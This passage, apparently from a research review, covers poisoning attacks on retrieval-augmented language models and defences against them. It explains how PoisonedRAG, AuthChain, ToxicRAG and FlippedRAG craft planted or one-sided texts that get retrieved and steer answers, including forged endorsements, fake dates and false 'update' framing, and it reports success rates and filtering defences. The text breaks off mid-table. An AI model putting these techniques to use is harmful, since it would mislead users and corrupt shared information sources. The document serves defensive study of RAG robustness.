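Li and colleagues ran the order test as a side check; their main question was whether models favour the user over the database. They took reading-comprehension passages based on Wikipedia and replaced the answer in each with another of the same kind, such as a different person's name. A model then reworded the passage so that the two versions weren't nearly identical. The researchers put one version in the user's message and the other in the retrieved text.

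When the retrieved text came first, the six models answered wrongly in 2.5% to 10.5% of cases if the database was wrong, and in 11.6% to 32.8% if the user was wrong. The later Llama3-8B had the same weakness, with error rates of 6.1% and 21.5%. Order explains part of this gap. When the user's passage came first, Vicuna's gap shrank from 23 percentage points to 1.5, but the other five models still had gaps of 5 to 13 points. The results fit the finding by Han and colleagues that instruction-tuning made most models easier to mislead through the user's turn. A dubious article may therefore influence the answer more if a user pastes it into the chat than if the retriever finds it.

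A document's label can also influence the model. In *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues (2024) asked Mistral, Llama 3 and GPT-4 to answer questions from retrieved passages and cite the ones they used. Only one passage for each question contained the answer. The researchers labelled passages as written by a human or by a language model, sometimes falsely, and measured whether the models cited the right passage.

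In one comparison, all the passages were human-written and only the labels changed. When the relevant passage was labelled human and the others were labelled machine-written, 57.4% of Llama 3's citations were correct, compared with 45.7% when the labels were reversed. For GPT-4, the figures were 69.1% and 65.8%. Across all the models and question sets, citation quality was about 3 to 18 percentage points higher when the relevant passage was labelled human. The bias also appeared when real first and last names replaced the word "human".

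The answers themselves changed much less. In the same comparison, Llama 3 answered 80.8% of the questions correctly with the favourable labels and 78.4% with the reversed ones, while GPT-4 did slightly better with the reversed ones. Such labels mostly affect which sources get credit, and that still matters to publishers that depend on visitors from AI search. Anyone can add a label like this, and attackers also forge stronger signs of authority.

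Well-known source names don't always make models more likely to accept a claim. In the news experiment, Metales and colleagues put the names of Reuters, AP and BBC News on the three identical copies. Acceptance of the false claims did not rise in any model, and in phi4 it fell from 90% to 55%, perhaps because three rival newsrooms rarely publish the same text word for word. Schuster and colleagues did find a preference for institutions, but unlike the reports in the news experiment, their sources disagreed with one another, so a model could use the label to choose between two answers.

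### Knowing that a source is bad and using it anyway

*The SMeL Test* (Synthetic Media Literacy; Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) examined source quality more directly. GPT-4o wrote documents about fictional government agencies, crimes and natural disasters in the style of *Encyclopedia Britannica*, the *New York Times*, Wikipedia, Reddit, the anonymous forum 4chan, a fan-fiction site, and rambling conspiratorial texts of unknown origin. Each document had a matching source label, and the prompt included an instruction to disregard untrustworthy sources.

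The test has three tasks. In the first, only an untrustworthy document contains the answer, and the model should reply that it doesn't know. In the second, a trustworthy document contradicts the untrustworthy one. In the third, the model writes a factual summary from both documents, and fails if the summary includes the untrustworthy document's claim. The table shows failure rates for the conspiratorial texts, with *Britannica* as the trustworthy source in the second and third tasks.

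| Model | Untrustworthy source alone | Contradicted by *Britannica* | Summary from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.2% | 32.5% | 40.2% |
| GPT-4o | 99.3% | 11.2% | 20.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 2.7% | 8.0% |
| o4-mini | 99.7% | 2.7% | 26.8% |
| o3 | 100.0% | 1.8% | 42.2% |

When *Britannica* and the conspiratorial text disagreed, OpenAI's o3 nearly always chose *Britannica*, yet it repeated the conspiratorial text every time when no better source was available. The model could evidently tell the sources apart, which makes crowding out more serious. A boost that pushes the recall notice out of the top-k removes the trustworthy document that would have led the model to reject the seller's claim.

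The three reasoning models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3) were best at resolving contradictions. This advantage did not fully extend to summaries, where GPT-4o failed less often than o3 or o4-mini. In a summary, the two sources may make different claims without contradicting each other, so the model does not have to choose between them.

Ahdritz and Kleiman also used 413 pairs of real news articles, one from Reuters and one from an unreliable site, and inserted a small contradictory detail into each. Models did worse than on the synthetic documents, probably because the two articles were closer in style. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was asked to choose between two colours for Colin Powell's shirt, it identified Reuters as the more trustworthy source but still gave the answer as unknown. In one of the summary tasks, it first generated a warning to itself about a fan-fiction page, but then named a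 grant programme that appeared only on that page.

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found a similar gap across twelve models. On logic problems, models that had correctly rejected a proposed answer when asked to check it then adopted the same answer 93% to 100% of the time when it was presented as outside evidence. Asking a model whether a source is reliable is therefore a poor test of whether it will use the source.

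### Relevance against reliability

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, took a less favourable view of how models evaluate sources. They collected real web paragraphs on contested questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and showed a model one paragraph for each side, in both orders. A paragraph's win rate was the share of these comparisons in which the model's answer agreed with it. They tested five models from 2023, including GPT-4 and Llama 2.

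The researchers then had a model edit the paragraphs. Adding scientific references, more information or a more objective tone left the win rate unchanged or lowered it, compared with a control edit that only added a thank-you to the reader. Making the text more relevant to the question raised the win rate substantially, even when the edit only added an opening sentence saying the text was about that question. Similarity to the question was also strongly correlated with winning among the unedited paragraphs, in every model except GPT-4.

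Retrievers and language models both favour text that is similar to the question, so writing a page to match a likely question can increase both its chance of entering the top-k and its influence on the answer when retrieved documents conflict.

The apparent conflict with the newer experiments, in which the source made a large difference, may come from what the models were shown. Wan and colleagues left out web addresses, publication dates and page headings, so a model could judge reliability only from the writing, while Schuster's tables and the SMeL documents named their sources. It is also debatable whether the models were wrong to ignore the added references. A language model had inserted them, so they were little evidence that a paragraph was true, even if a person might find it more credible with citations.

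### Whether newer models weigh sources better

Naphade reports that larger models are less easily swayed. The curve fitted to ten Llama and Qwen models implies an average shift in the probability of "yes" of about 0.15 for a model with 8 billion parameters and 0.12 for one with 70 billion. The difference is modest, and a small shift could also come from a model ignoring good and bad evidence alike. In the SMeL Test, larger models within the Llama and Gemma families did not clearly outperform smaller ones.

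The evidence on reasoning is mixed. Naphade found that step-by-step reasoning moved the average probability by less than half a percentage point, but the models had answered before the prompt asked them to reason. The SMeL models that reasoned before answering did much better on contradictions.

The best evidence on current models comes from Shao and colleagues, who tested Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 2,976 small puzzles. Each puzzle has a hidden yes-or-no fact and two sources that each issue three reports. A single report is right 65% of the time. The researchers varied how strongly the reports from one source depend on each other, using four levels that run from independent errors to pure copies. At these levels, three agreeing reports from one source are worth 3, 1.7, 1.3 and 1 independent reports, respectively. The prompt disclosed how accurate the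 reports were and how strongly they depended on each other, so every puzzle had an exactly correct probability.

The models answered each puzzle with and without an instruction to count each source only once. When the reports were independent, Opus and Sol followed the instruction in all 744 cases, and their average squared error rose by 0.044. Following the rule exactly produces that same error, so their answers without the instruction must have been almost exactly right. The instruction increased Haiku's error by 0.030 when the reports were independent and reduced it by 0.030 when they were copies, which suggests that Haiku had been double counting the copies.

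The strongest new models can thus combine reports correctly when a prompt states how the reports are related. But web pages seldom disclose that they paraphrase the same press release, and a model can't discount repeated reports for sharing a source if it doesn't know that they do. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 also accepted a lone false sentence almost every time, so skill at weighing several reports doesn't protect a model that receives only one. A RAG system could record where each passage came from and pass that on to the model, but the designer would still need to check how the particular model responds, since Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected true reports as well as false ones when told that they shared an origin.

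## Five planted texts among millions

In the experiments on conflicting documents, researchers put the false texts directly into the model's context. An attacker usually has to get them there through the retriever, which picks a handful of texts from a database that may hold millions. Zou and colleagues tested such an attack, PoisonedRAG. They planted five texts for each targeted question in a database of 2,681,468 clean ones, and the system gave the attacker's answer to 97% of those questions.

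### Two conditions for a planted text

The attacker picks some questions in advance and chooses a false answer for each, such as "Tim Cook" for "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" The attacker can add a few texts to the database but cannot read what is already there, and can neither inspect nor query the language model. In the black-box version of the attack, the retriever is also unknown. In the white-box version, the attacker has the retriever's internal parameters, which is realistic when a system uses a publicly available retriever.

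Call the targeted questions Q₁ to Q_M, the chosen answers R₁ to R_M, the clean database D and the set of planted texts Γ. Let E(Q; D ∪ Γ) be the top-k texts that the retriever returns for question Q from the poisoned database. The attacker chooses Γ to maximise

(1/M) · Σᵢ 1[ LLM(Qᵢ, E(Qᵢ; D ∪ Γ)) = Rᵢ ]

where 1[…] equals 1 if the system gives the chosen answer and 0 otherwise. This quantity is the attack success rate, the share of targeted questions on which the system gives the attacker's answer.

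Zou and colleagues derive two conditions from the formula. The retrieval condition is that the planted text must be among the top-k results for its question, since otherwise the model never receives it. The generation condition is that the model must give the chosen answer when it reads the planted text alone. A text that meets the generation condition is more likely to produce that answer when the context also contains other texts.

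The two conditions can conflict. A text that only repeats the question will match it almost perfectly but won't supply an answer, while a persuasive false article may not resemble the question enough for the retriever to return it. Each PoisonedRAG text therefore has two parts, one that matches the question and one that states the false answer. The researchers compared this method with simpler attacks on Natural Questions, a set of questions answered from Wikipedia. Every attack planted five texts per question, and the retriever returned five texts for each question.

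| What the attacker planted | Share of the five places filled | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| The question itself | 100% | 3% |
| Random characters tuned to match many questions | 99% | 1% |
| Characters tuned only to trigger the false answer | 0% | 2% |
| An instruction to give the false answer | 73% | 62% |
| The false claim alone | 48% | 69% |
| PoisonedRAG (black-box) | 96% | 97% |

Attacks that met only one condition failed almost completely, but the false claim alone did fairly well because a passage about OpenAI's chief executive already resembles a question about that person. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia page, false claims alone filled 99% of the places and succeeded every time.

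Two planted texts can meet the generation condition together even when neither does alone. *InceptionRAG* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) split a false claim across two such texts, and models drew the false conclusion from the pair.

### High success rates on models from 2023

Zou and colleagues drew 100 questions from each of three sets. The third set, MS-MARCO, contains real queries to Microsoft's Bing and a database of web documents. They used GPT-4 to write a wrong answer to each question. The last column shows the range across eight models.

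| Question set | Clean texts | Correct answers before the attack | Attack success, PaLM 2 | Attack success, all models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 70% | 97% | 88–97% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 80% | 99% | 93–99% |
| MS-MARCO | 8,841,823 | 83% | 91% | 89–96% |

These results are for the black-box attack. Knowing the retriever's parameters made little difference, and with PaLM 2 the white-box attack did no better on any of the three datasets. An attack counted as successful if the attacker's chosen answer appeared anywhere in the reply, which slightly overstates the success rate. When the researchers checked GPT-4's replies on Natural Questions by hand, the rate fell from 97% to 92%.

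The eight models are PaLM 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, and versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna. All are now badly dated, so the percentages describe the systems of 2023.

The attack barely affected other questions. Among 1,000 questions the attacker had not targeted, the retriever returned a planted text for 0.3%, and none of the answers changed. In the white-box version, 0.4% of the answers changed. An owner who tested the poisoned system on a random sample of questions would probably find nothing wrong.

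### When no clean text is left

Five texts among 2.7 million make up about 0.0002% of the database, but that proportion matters little because the planted texts only have to outscore the few clean texts that would otherwise reach the top five. Zou and colleagues repeated the attack on a Wikipedia collection of 21,015,324 passages and still succeeded on 94% to 100% of the questions. However, *SilentRetrieval* (2026) cites a benchmark of 13 attacks and seven defences in which attacks were less effective on expanded databases. A larger database could well weaken an attack if the additions include more good answers to the targeted question.

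When the retriever returns five texts (k = 5) and all five are planted, the context contains no clean text. If an attacker planted the same five texts naming Tim Cook as OpenAI's chief executive in two worlds where different people held the job, the model would receive an identical context in both. No method that reads only those five texts can therefore work out who really runs the company, however well it reasons or compares sources.

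The correct answer has to come from somewhere else, such as the model's prior knowledge or another search. Occasionally, Zou and colleagues found, an attack failed because the planted texts happened to mention the correct answer, which the model then gave. They also attacked an agent that could search several times before answering. It gave the attacker's answer 72% of the time on Natural Questions, 58% on HotpotQA and 52% on MS-MARCO, well below the rates for a single search.

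In the PoisonedRAG technical report, Zou and colleagues also set how many of the five retrieved texts were planted. The table shows attack success in the black-box version.

| Planted texts among the five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

When the system was given one planted text and four clean ones, it gave the attacker's answer about half the time. "Clean" only means that the attacker didn't write the text. Many clean texts are about the right topic without answering the question, and the system got 30% of the Natural Questions wrong before any attack. The planted text always answers the question directly, so it may often be competing with only one clean text that does the same.

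This is also why a larger k is only a partial remedy. When the retriever returned 50 texts, at most five of them planted, the attack still succeeded on 41% of the HotpotQA questions. An attacker can also respond to a larger k by planting more texts. Writing each one took one to three GPT-4 queries on average, which the attacker pays for once, whereas the system's owner pays to process the longer context for every question.

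### Filters that look for odd text

Zou and colleagues tried several other defences, including rewording the question before searching, in the hope that texts tailored to the original wording would no longer match. GPT-4 wrote five paraphrases of each question. Attack success fell from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions, from 99% to 93% on HotpotQA and from 91% to 79% on MS-MARCO. Retrievers compare meanings, which paraphrases preserve, so they still returned most of the planted texts.

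Another defence flagged texts with high perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. Garbled text has high perplexity, but GPT-4 had written the false claims in the planted texts, and they were as fluent as ordinary prose. Any threshold strict enough to catch most of the planted texts also flagged a large share of the clean database.

Removing exact duplicates had no effect on the attack, because GPT-4 had worded each planted text differently. Self-RAG and CRAG are more elaborate designs that check whether the retrieved texts are relevant or useful. The black-box version of the attack still succeeded against them on 73% to 87% of questions, because the planted texts were highly relevant.

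Later defences look at the retrieved texts as a group. *GuardRAG* (2026) describes one that retrieves extra texts, removes duplicates, clusters the rest by meaning and discards suspicious clusters. The method needs a visible pattern, so it works less well when only a few planted texts are retrieved. It may also discard honest documents because they agree closely, as accurate reports of the same recall would. *CamoDocs* (2026) reports that current defences can fail when the attacker adapts to them, and that defences which erase a lot of text make the system much less useful for questions that depend on retrieval. Other researchers use the model's attention to find planted texts, or trace a wrong answer back to the text that caused it.

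### One answer from each document

A different approach is to limit how much each retrieved text can affect the answer, since some may be planted. RobustRAG, introduced in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), divides the retrieved passages into small groups, has the model answer from each group separately, and then combines the answers. A planted passage can corrupt its own group's answer but can't affect the answers from the other groups.

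Combining the answers is difficult because the same answer can be worded differently, as with "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest". One version of RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each separate answer, counts each keyword once per answer, and keeps the frequent ones. The model then writes a final answer from those keywords without seeing the passages again. A planted passage that repeats "Mount Fuji" 50 times still adds only one to the count. The other version combines the answers as the model writes, by calculating the next token's probabilities separately for each group at every step and adding them up. No probability can exceed 1, so one corrupted group has limited influence on the total.

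Suppose the retriever returns ten passages about the kettle and the model answers from each one separately. Six answers mention the recall and four contain nothing useful. If an attacker adds one passage, it displaces one of the ten. At worst, this leaves five answers that mention the recall against one from the planted passage, whatever that passage contains.

Xiang and colleagues turn this reasoning into a guarantee. Let a be the correct answer, k′ the number of planted passages, and M a score for the quality of a response. The system is τ-robust on a question if

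M(r′, a) ≥ τ for every possible response r′

where the possible responses include every one that an attacker could cause by inserting k′ passages, with any content and in any position. The attacker may know the defence, the model, the database and the question. If M is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the share of questions with τ = 1 is the certified accuracy.

On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about current events, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack, and an ordinary RAG system answered 69%. RobustRAG's certified accuracy was 38%, while the ordinary system had none. For that 38% of questions, no planted passages within the limit could have produced a wrong answer. The remaining questions have no such guarantee, although attacks on them may still fail. In practice, RobustRAG cut the success rate of PoisonedRAG and of injected instructions from over 90% to about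 10%.

The tests focused on small numbers of planted passages, such as one among ten. The guarantee can only hold if useful clean passages outnumber planted ones. Xiang and colleagues point out that otherwise even a person couldn't answer accurately from the passages. RobustRAG limits the influence of each passage, but when five planted texts fill all five places, it collects five separate answers that all name Tim Cook.

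*Uncovering Competing Poisoning Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test. Black-box PoisonedRAG filled nearly all the retrieved places and succeeded on 74% of questions, and on 76% when the RobustRAG defence was used. Another defence, TrustRAG, reduced the figure to 5%, although white-box PoisonedRAG still succeeded 34% of the time. TrustRAG uses similarities among the planted texts and also what the model learned in training, which the attacker did not write. That knowledge is missing when the question concerns something the model never learned, such as last week's product recall.

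Separate reading also requires the model to produce several answers instead of one, and the model may miss an answer that depends on two documents together. But separate reading protects against a false claim split across two texts, and Zhang and colleagues propose a defence of this type against their own attack.

Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-RAG*, avoid the repeated answers by doing the comparison before the model writes anything. Their method retrieves K texts, forms every possible combination of n of them, and represents each combination as a vector. It then looks for the smallest region that contains more than half of these vectors and builds the model's input from the combination at its centre. If ε of the K texts are planted, the combinations made entirely of clean texts form a majority when

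C(K − ε, n) > ½ · C(K, n)

where C(K, n) is the number of ways to choose n texts from K. With ten texts there are 45 pairs. Two planted texts leave 28 clean pairs, which is a majority, but three leave only 21. Larger combinations tolerate fewer planted texts, since each combination is more likely to include one. For combinations of three, even two planted texts among ten are too many.

When a fifth of the retrieved texts were planted, PRA-RAG held attack success to 1% on MS-MARCO and answered 71% of the questions correctly. Its mathematical guarantee is weaker than RobustRAG's in one respect, because it only limits how far planted texts can move the vector that represents the retrieved material, and a small movement might still change the answer.

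### Attacks with a single text

Defences that rely on a clean majority would be most useful against an attacker who can plant only one text. Several newer attacks work within that limit. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that planting one text per question is more feasible and harder to notice than planting five, and *One Shot Dominance* (2025) presents AuthChain, an attack that also plants only one.

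An AuthChain text covers everything the question mentions and how those things are related, so it reads like a complete answer, while an honest page may contain only part of one. It also claims support from a respected institution and gives a recent date. The experiment used the full databases and retrieved five texts per question. GPT-4o gave the attacker's answer on 88% of questions from HotpotQA, 84% from MS-MARCO and 81% from Natural Questions. The corresponding rates for PoisonedRAG, when limited to one text, were 54%, 25% and 44%.

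The claimed authority mattered most when the planted text was outnumbered. The researchers chose 118 questions that GPT-3.5 could answer unaided and mixed false documents with correct ones. When three-quarters of the documents were correct, GPT-4o followed the plain false documents on 2.5% of the questions, but on 46.1% after the researchers added invented endorsements and dates. This result differs from the news experiment by Metales and colleagues, in which well-known outlets' names did not make false claims more credible. A text that explains why the older answer no longer holds may work better than an ordinary report attributed to a well-known outlet.

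Two defences reduced AuthChain's success considerably. AstuteRAG compares the retrieved texts with the model's internal knowledge, and lowered the attack's success on GPT-4o to between 23% and 40%. InstructRAG, which prompts the model to explain how the texts support its answer, gave similar figures. Three rounds of earlier conversation on the same topic also lowered AuthChain's success on GPT-3.5, from 90% to 61% on HotpotQA, perhaps because the conversation contained evidence for the correct answer.

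*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents the false answer as an update. The planted text states the accepted answer, invents an event that overturned it and lists institutions that supposedly agree. Across three question sets and four small models, the attack succeeded on 61% to 91% of the questions, and it matched or beat AuthChain and the other single-text attacks in every comparison.

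However, those figures come from a very small database. For Natural Questions, Lu and colleagues indexed only 115 to 127 clean passages and 100 planted texts, one for each targeted question. On average, nearly half of the top five texts were planted, although each question had only one planted text of its own. Texts aimed at other questions had apparently displaced clean passages, so the test did not isolate the effect of one planted text among four clean ones.

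The results for MS-MARCO are more informative, because that index held 9,139 clean passages. A planted text reached the top five for only 66% of the questions, and the attack succeeded on 61% to 63%. This suggests that retrieval was the main obstacle and the models usually gave the attacker's answer once the text was retrieved. AuthChain's results come from full databases, so they are better evidence that one text can be enough.

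### Rivals after the same question

Most of these experiments have a single attacker, but a question whose answer is worth manipulating, such as which of two game consoles is better, may attract several. Chen and colleagues let seven attack methods compete, with each attacker in a round promoting a different wrong answer to the same question. The table shows four of the seven methods.

| Attack method | Success alone | Success against rivals |
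|---|---|---|
| GASLITE | 87% | 58% |
| PoisonedRAG (white-box) | 84% | 12% |
| PoisonedRAG (black-box) | 74% | 8% |
| AdvDecoding | 49% | 11% |

Attackers can also displace each other's texts. When rivals plant texts that match the question even better, PoisonedRAG's texts drop out of the top-k along with the clean ones. GASLITE, which uses the retriever's internals to rank its texts as high as possible, kept most of its success against rivals. AdvDecoding was far weaker than black-box PoisonedRAG when each attacked alone, but did better when attackers competed.

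Chen and colleagues summarise the contests with the Bradley–Terry model, which also underlies many sports rankings. Each method i has a strength θᵢ, and the probability that it beats method j is

e^θᵢ / (e^θᵢ + e^θⱼ)

GASLITE's strength is 1.69 and that of black-box PoisonedRAG is −0.23, so GASLITE should win about 87% of their contests.

Users may still get wrong answers even when each attacker's success rate is low. The 8% is the rate at which the system gave the particular wrong answer PoisonedRAG was promoting. When PoisonedRAG lost, the system may have given a rival's wrong answer instead of the right one. Timing also matters. ContentPoison, a weak method, won 10% of the time when it and a rival planted their texts simultaneously, never when it went first, and 40% of the time when it could see the rival's texts before writing its own. When people keep competing to influence the answer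 to a question, the latest to plant texts may have an advantage.

### Newer models

Zhang and colleagues ran PoisonedRAG on Gemini 2.0 Flash, with two planted texts among ten. It succeeded on 32% of Natural Questions, 76% of HotpotQA and 51% of MS-MARCO. These rates are well below the original ones, but the planted texts also made up a much smaller share of the context, so the drop doesn't show that the model was more resistant. The split claim, strengthened with optimised wording, succeeded on 83% to 90% of questions in the same sets. It worked less well on small models (46% on Natural Questions with Llama 2 7B), probably because they often failed to connect the two texts.

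Chen and colleagues found the same general pattern of competition in newer models, including Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, though these too are now older models. Jeripity Venkata's tests of GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are a closer guide to the extreme case in which only planted text remains. Both models nearly always adopted a lone false sentence, but rarely did so when the prompt told them to rely on their own knowledge. A newer model can therefore reject planted text even when no other text remains, if it learned the answer in training and the prompt lets it use that knowledge. Neither condition is likely to hold for a company assistant that answers from internal files.

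### Whether attackers can write to the database

A sceptic can object that these experiments assume the hardest part of the attack, which is getting write access to the database. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that they assume this access and don't examine whether any real system grants it. Outsiders can't add texts to a hospital system that loads only the hospital's own guidelines, and *One Shot Dominance* lists private databases with strict access controls among the settings it did not test.

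Zou and colleagues answer that many databases draw on sources that anyone can change. They cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. A few planted texts total only a few hundred tokens, so a handful of successful edits would be enough. But their experiment added the texts to a copy of Wikipedia. A real edit would also have to survive Wikipedia's human editors until the system next copied the page.

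Even then, the text may not reach the database in the form the attacker wrote. *Confundo* (2026) points out that real systems split documents into chunks before storing them, and that existing attacks work only when the documents aren't split, for example because they are short. Splitting can separate the part that matches the question from the part that states the false answer, or leave both surrounded by unrelated text. *Confundo* presents an attack designed for systems that split documents.

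The attacker also has to anticipate the question, but not its exact wording. In tests by Chen and colleagues, black-box PoisonedRAG succeeded 73% of the time on reworded questions and 74% on the originals. Many attacks don't need a list of questions. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, 31 of the 64 attack papers describe attacks that target a whole range of future questions or try to extract unknown contents from a database, while only two of the 56 defence papers address such threats.

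The strength of the objection depends on who can add text. It is strong for a small collection in which someone approves every document, but much weaker for a company wiki that any employee can edit, or for AI search, where anyone can publish a page. Researchers have since tried the attack on AI search with ordinary web posts. Xiang and colleagues expect an attacker on the open web to control only a few of the top results, because the search engine ranks pages from many owners. RobustRAG's guarantee can apply in that situation if enough of the other results answer the question, which they may not do for an obscure product with only two or three pages about it.

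## True but one-sided sources

Most defences against planted falsehoods are designed to find the false statement or outvote it. An attacker can get around both by planting true passages. When people disagree about a policy, there are usually good arguments on each side, and a system that passes only five documents to the model has to leave most of them out. Anyone who can influence which arguments are left out can influence the answer using only true statements.

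### Ten true arguments and five places

Suppose a database holds ten true arguments about whether a town should close its centre to cars, five for and five against. The retriever gives the model four of the arguments for closure and one against. The model then writes that closure would mean cleaner air, fewer injuries, less noise and busier cafés, although some disabled residents would have further to travel.

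A fact-checker would find all five statements here true and accurately cited. The answer is flawed because it omits four arguments against closure, which checking statements one at a time can't reveal. If each argument for closure counts as +1 and each argument against as −1, the full set averages 0, while the five the model received average (4 − 1)/5 = 0.6.

A selection of sources can also be one-sided by accident. If there are five arguments on each side, 50 of the 252 ways to choose five of them give a four-to-one split. Accidental splits favour each side equally often, so they roughly cancel out over many questions, whereas an attacker favours the same side every time. A slant is therefore easier to establish over a few hundred questions than from one answer.

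Wu and Saxena (2025), in *Epistemic Bias Injection*, tested an automated fact-checker on planted one-sided passages and on honest ones. The checker compares sentences with Wikipedia and labels them as supported, refuted or impossible to judge. Of the sentences it could judge, it labelled 73% to 79% as supported in the planted passages but only 63% in the honest ones, so a filter based on it would have removed more honest text than planted text. The checker is rough, and its labels don't prove that the planted passages were true.

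In *Factual Yet One-Sided* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), two people checked 252 of the 588 planted documents against their sources, which were passages from ProCon, a website that collects arguments for and against contested policies. After settling their disagreements, they found that the sources supported every verifiable claim. This shows that the planted documents reported the arguments faithfully, which is slightly weaker than showing that every claim was true.

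### Measuring a slant and filtering it out

Wu and Saxena measure slant with the same kind of vectors that retrievers use. They take a handful of passages that answer the same question from different viewpoints, and find the direction in which the passages' vectors vary most. Since the topic is the same throughout, they expect this direction to reflect stance. The polarization score of a text d is its position along that direction:

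PS(d) = u · E(d)

where E(d) is the text's vector and u is the direction, a vector of length 1. As a test, GPT-5.2 rated 350 passages on a seven-point scale from strongly opposed to strongly in favour. The two rankings agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.91.

The epistemic bias of an answer is then the change that the planted passages cause:

B = PS(answer after planting) − PS(answer before planting)

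People can use this definition without agreeing on what a neutral answer would be, but it doesn't establish whether the original answer was fair. If a database already leaned heavily towards closing the town centre, a resident who added the missing objections would also count as causing epistemic bias.

The main experiment used 452 controversial questions and 4,662 Wikipedia pages. The attacker couldn't see the database, and planted up to ten passages per question that all took the same side but used different evidence and wording. When ten were planted, planted passages outnumbered relevant honest ones 98 to 1 in the top five results across all questions. All three models tested, including GPT-4.1, shifted their answers towards the planted side by similar amounts, even though the prompt instructed them to think critically about the passages.

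Narrower questions were harder to slant. On two other question sets, 20% to 37% of the attacker's passages failed to lean consistently to one side, compared with about 2% on the controversial questions. It is hard to write a true passage that departs far from the accepted answer when the facts leave little room for interpretation. In *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases*, Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala (2025) similarly found that stereotyped documents influenced answers most when the question's context left the answer open.

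Wu and Saxena's defence, BiasDef, uses the same score as a filter. To succeed, a planted passage has to match the question closely and also take a strong position. BiasDef therefore looks for a relevance threshold t at which the stances of the passages below it differ most from those above it:

t* = the t that maximises KL( q_below ‖ q_above )

Here q_below and q_above are the distributions of polarization scores below and above the threshold, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. BiasDef discards every passage that scores above the threshold and gives the model the five most relevant passages that remain.

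With five or ten passages planted, BiasDef cut their share of the top five passages to about 20%, and removed them all for more than 70% of questions. The average bias of the answers fell by a factor of 5.1 for Llama 3, 6.3 for a DeepSeek model and 8.6 for GPT-4.1. However, the polarization score was also used in choosing the planted passages and grading the answers, so a separate judge of the answers would have made the test stronger.

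BiasDef worsens retrieval even without an attack, because it always discards the passages that match the question best. In that case, the measure of relevant genuine passages in the top five fell from 0.64 to 0.56. The filter also can't distinguish a planted cluster from a genuine one. If the most relevant pages all favour one side because the evidence does, BiasDef may discard them.

An attacker could try to evade the filter with milder passages, but Wu and Saxena point out that these would also move the answer less.

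### Fewer than two planted documents in five

Yang and colleagues did use a separate judge. They wrote planted documents on 42 controversial topics, including electronic voting and the sale of birth control without a prescription, and tested five questions on each. The planted documents all supported the proposal in one version of the database, the pro corpus, and all opposed it in the other, the con corpus. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 received the five highest-ranked documents and had to answer from them alone, without refusing or objecting that they were insufficient. That instruction may have enlarged the effect, since a model with more freedom could point out that its sources were one-sided.

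GPT-5 mini then labelled each answer as pro, con or neutral, and the bias score, which the paper calls the stance score, is

s = (pro answers − con answers) / all valid answers

A positive score means the answers lean towards support, and a negative score means they lean towards opposition. The formula leaves out refusals and blocked answers, because counting them as neutral would make a model that refused to answer look balanced. A score of 0 could come from either 210 even-handed answers or 105 that argue for the proposal and 105 that argue against it.

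Without planted documents, the score was +0.043. At the highest dose, the planted documents made up 18.9% of the pro and con documents on the average topic, and the score moved to +0.373 in the pro corpus and −0.325 in the con corpus. Even when their share was 6.4%, the answers leaned towards the planted side, with scores of +0.115 in the pro corpus and −0.129 in the con corpus.

The attacker got this effect with a minority of the documents in the context. At the highest dose, an average of 1.7 of the five documents were planted in the pro corpus and 1.4 in the con corpus. Four other recent models also leaned towards the planted side, with scores from +0.318 to +0.495 in the pro corpus and from −0.095 to −0.424 in the con corpus. Gemma 4 31B moved much less than the others in the con corpus.

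An attacker can get a similar result without writing any new arguments. In *FlippedRAG*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) added a short string of text to the front of existing ProCon documents to raise their rank for a chosen question. The system passed three documents to the model. Depending on the model, the retriever and the side being promoted, the attack flipped 30% to 57% of the answers, whereas asking the same question twice without an attack changed 7% to 10%.

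RobustRAG had cut the success rate of planted false claims to about 10%, but FlippedRAG still flipped 40% to 47% of answers when RobustRAG was in use. RobustRAG works by outvoting a wrong answer, but an opinionated document contains many phrases that favour its side rather than one wrong answer.

The manipulation also affected readers in a controlled experiment, where people who used the manipulated system rated their support for medical aid in dying at 2.66 out of 7, compared with 4.70 in the control group. *Topic-FlipRAG* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended the attack to groups of related questions, and users' opinions moved by more than 16%.

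### Balancing the evidence

Yang and colleagues tested a remedy that balances the documents given to the model, without trying to identify planted ones. A small classifier labels the 20 highest-ranked documents as pro, con or neutral, and the system gives the model two pro, two con and one neutral. If there are too few of one kind, the system searches down to rank 50 for more. The complete method also adds a prompt warning the model that its documents may be unbalanced and instructing it to weigh the strongest evidence on each side.

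The table gives the scores at two doses, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The intervals show how much a score might vary with a different sample of topics.

| Defence | Pro corpus, 11.9% planted | Pro corpus, 18.9% planted | Con corpus, 11.9% planted | Con corpus, 18.9% planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
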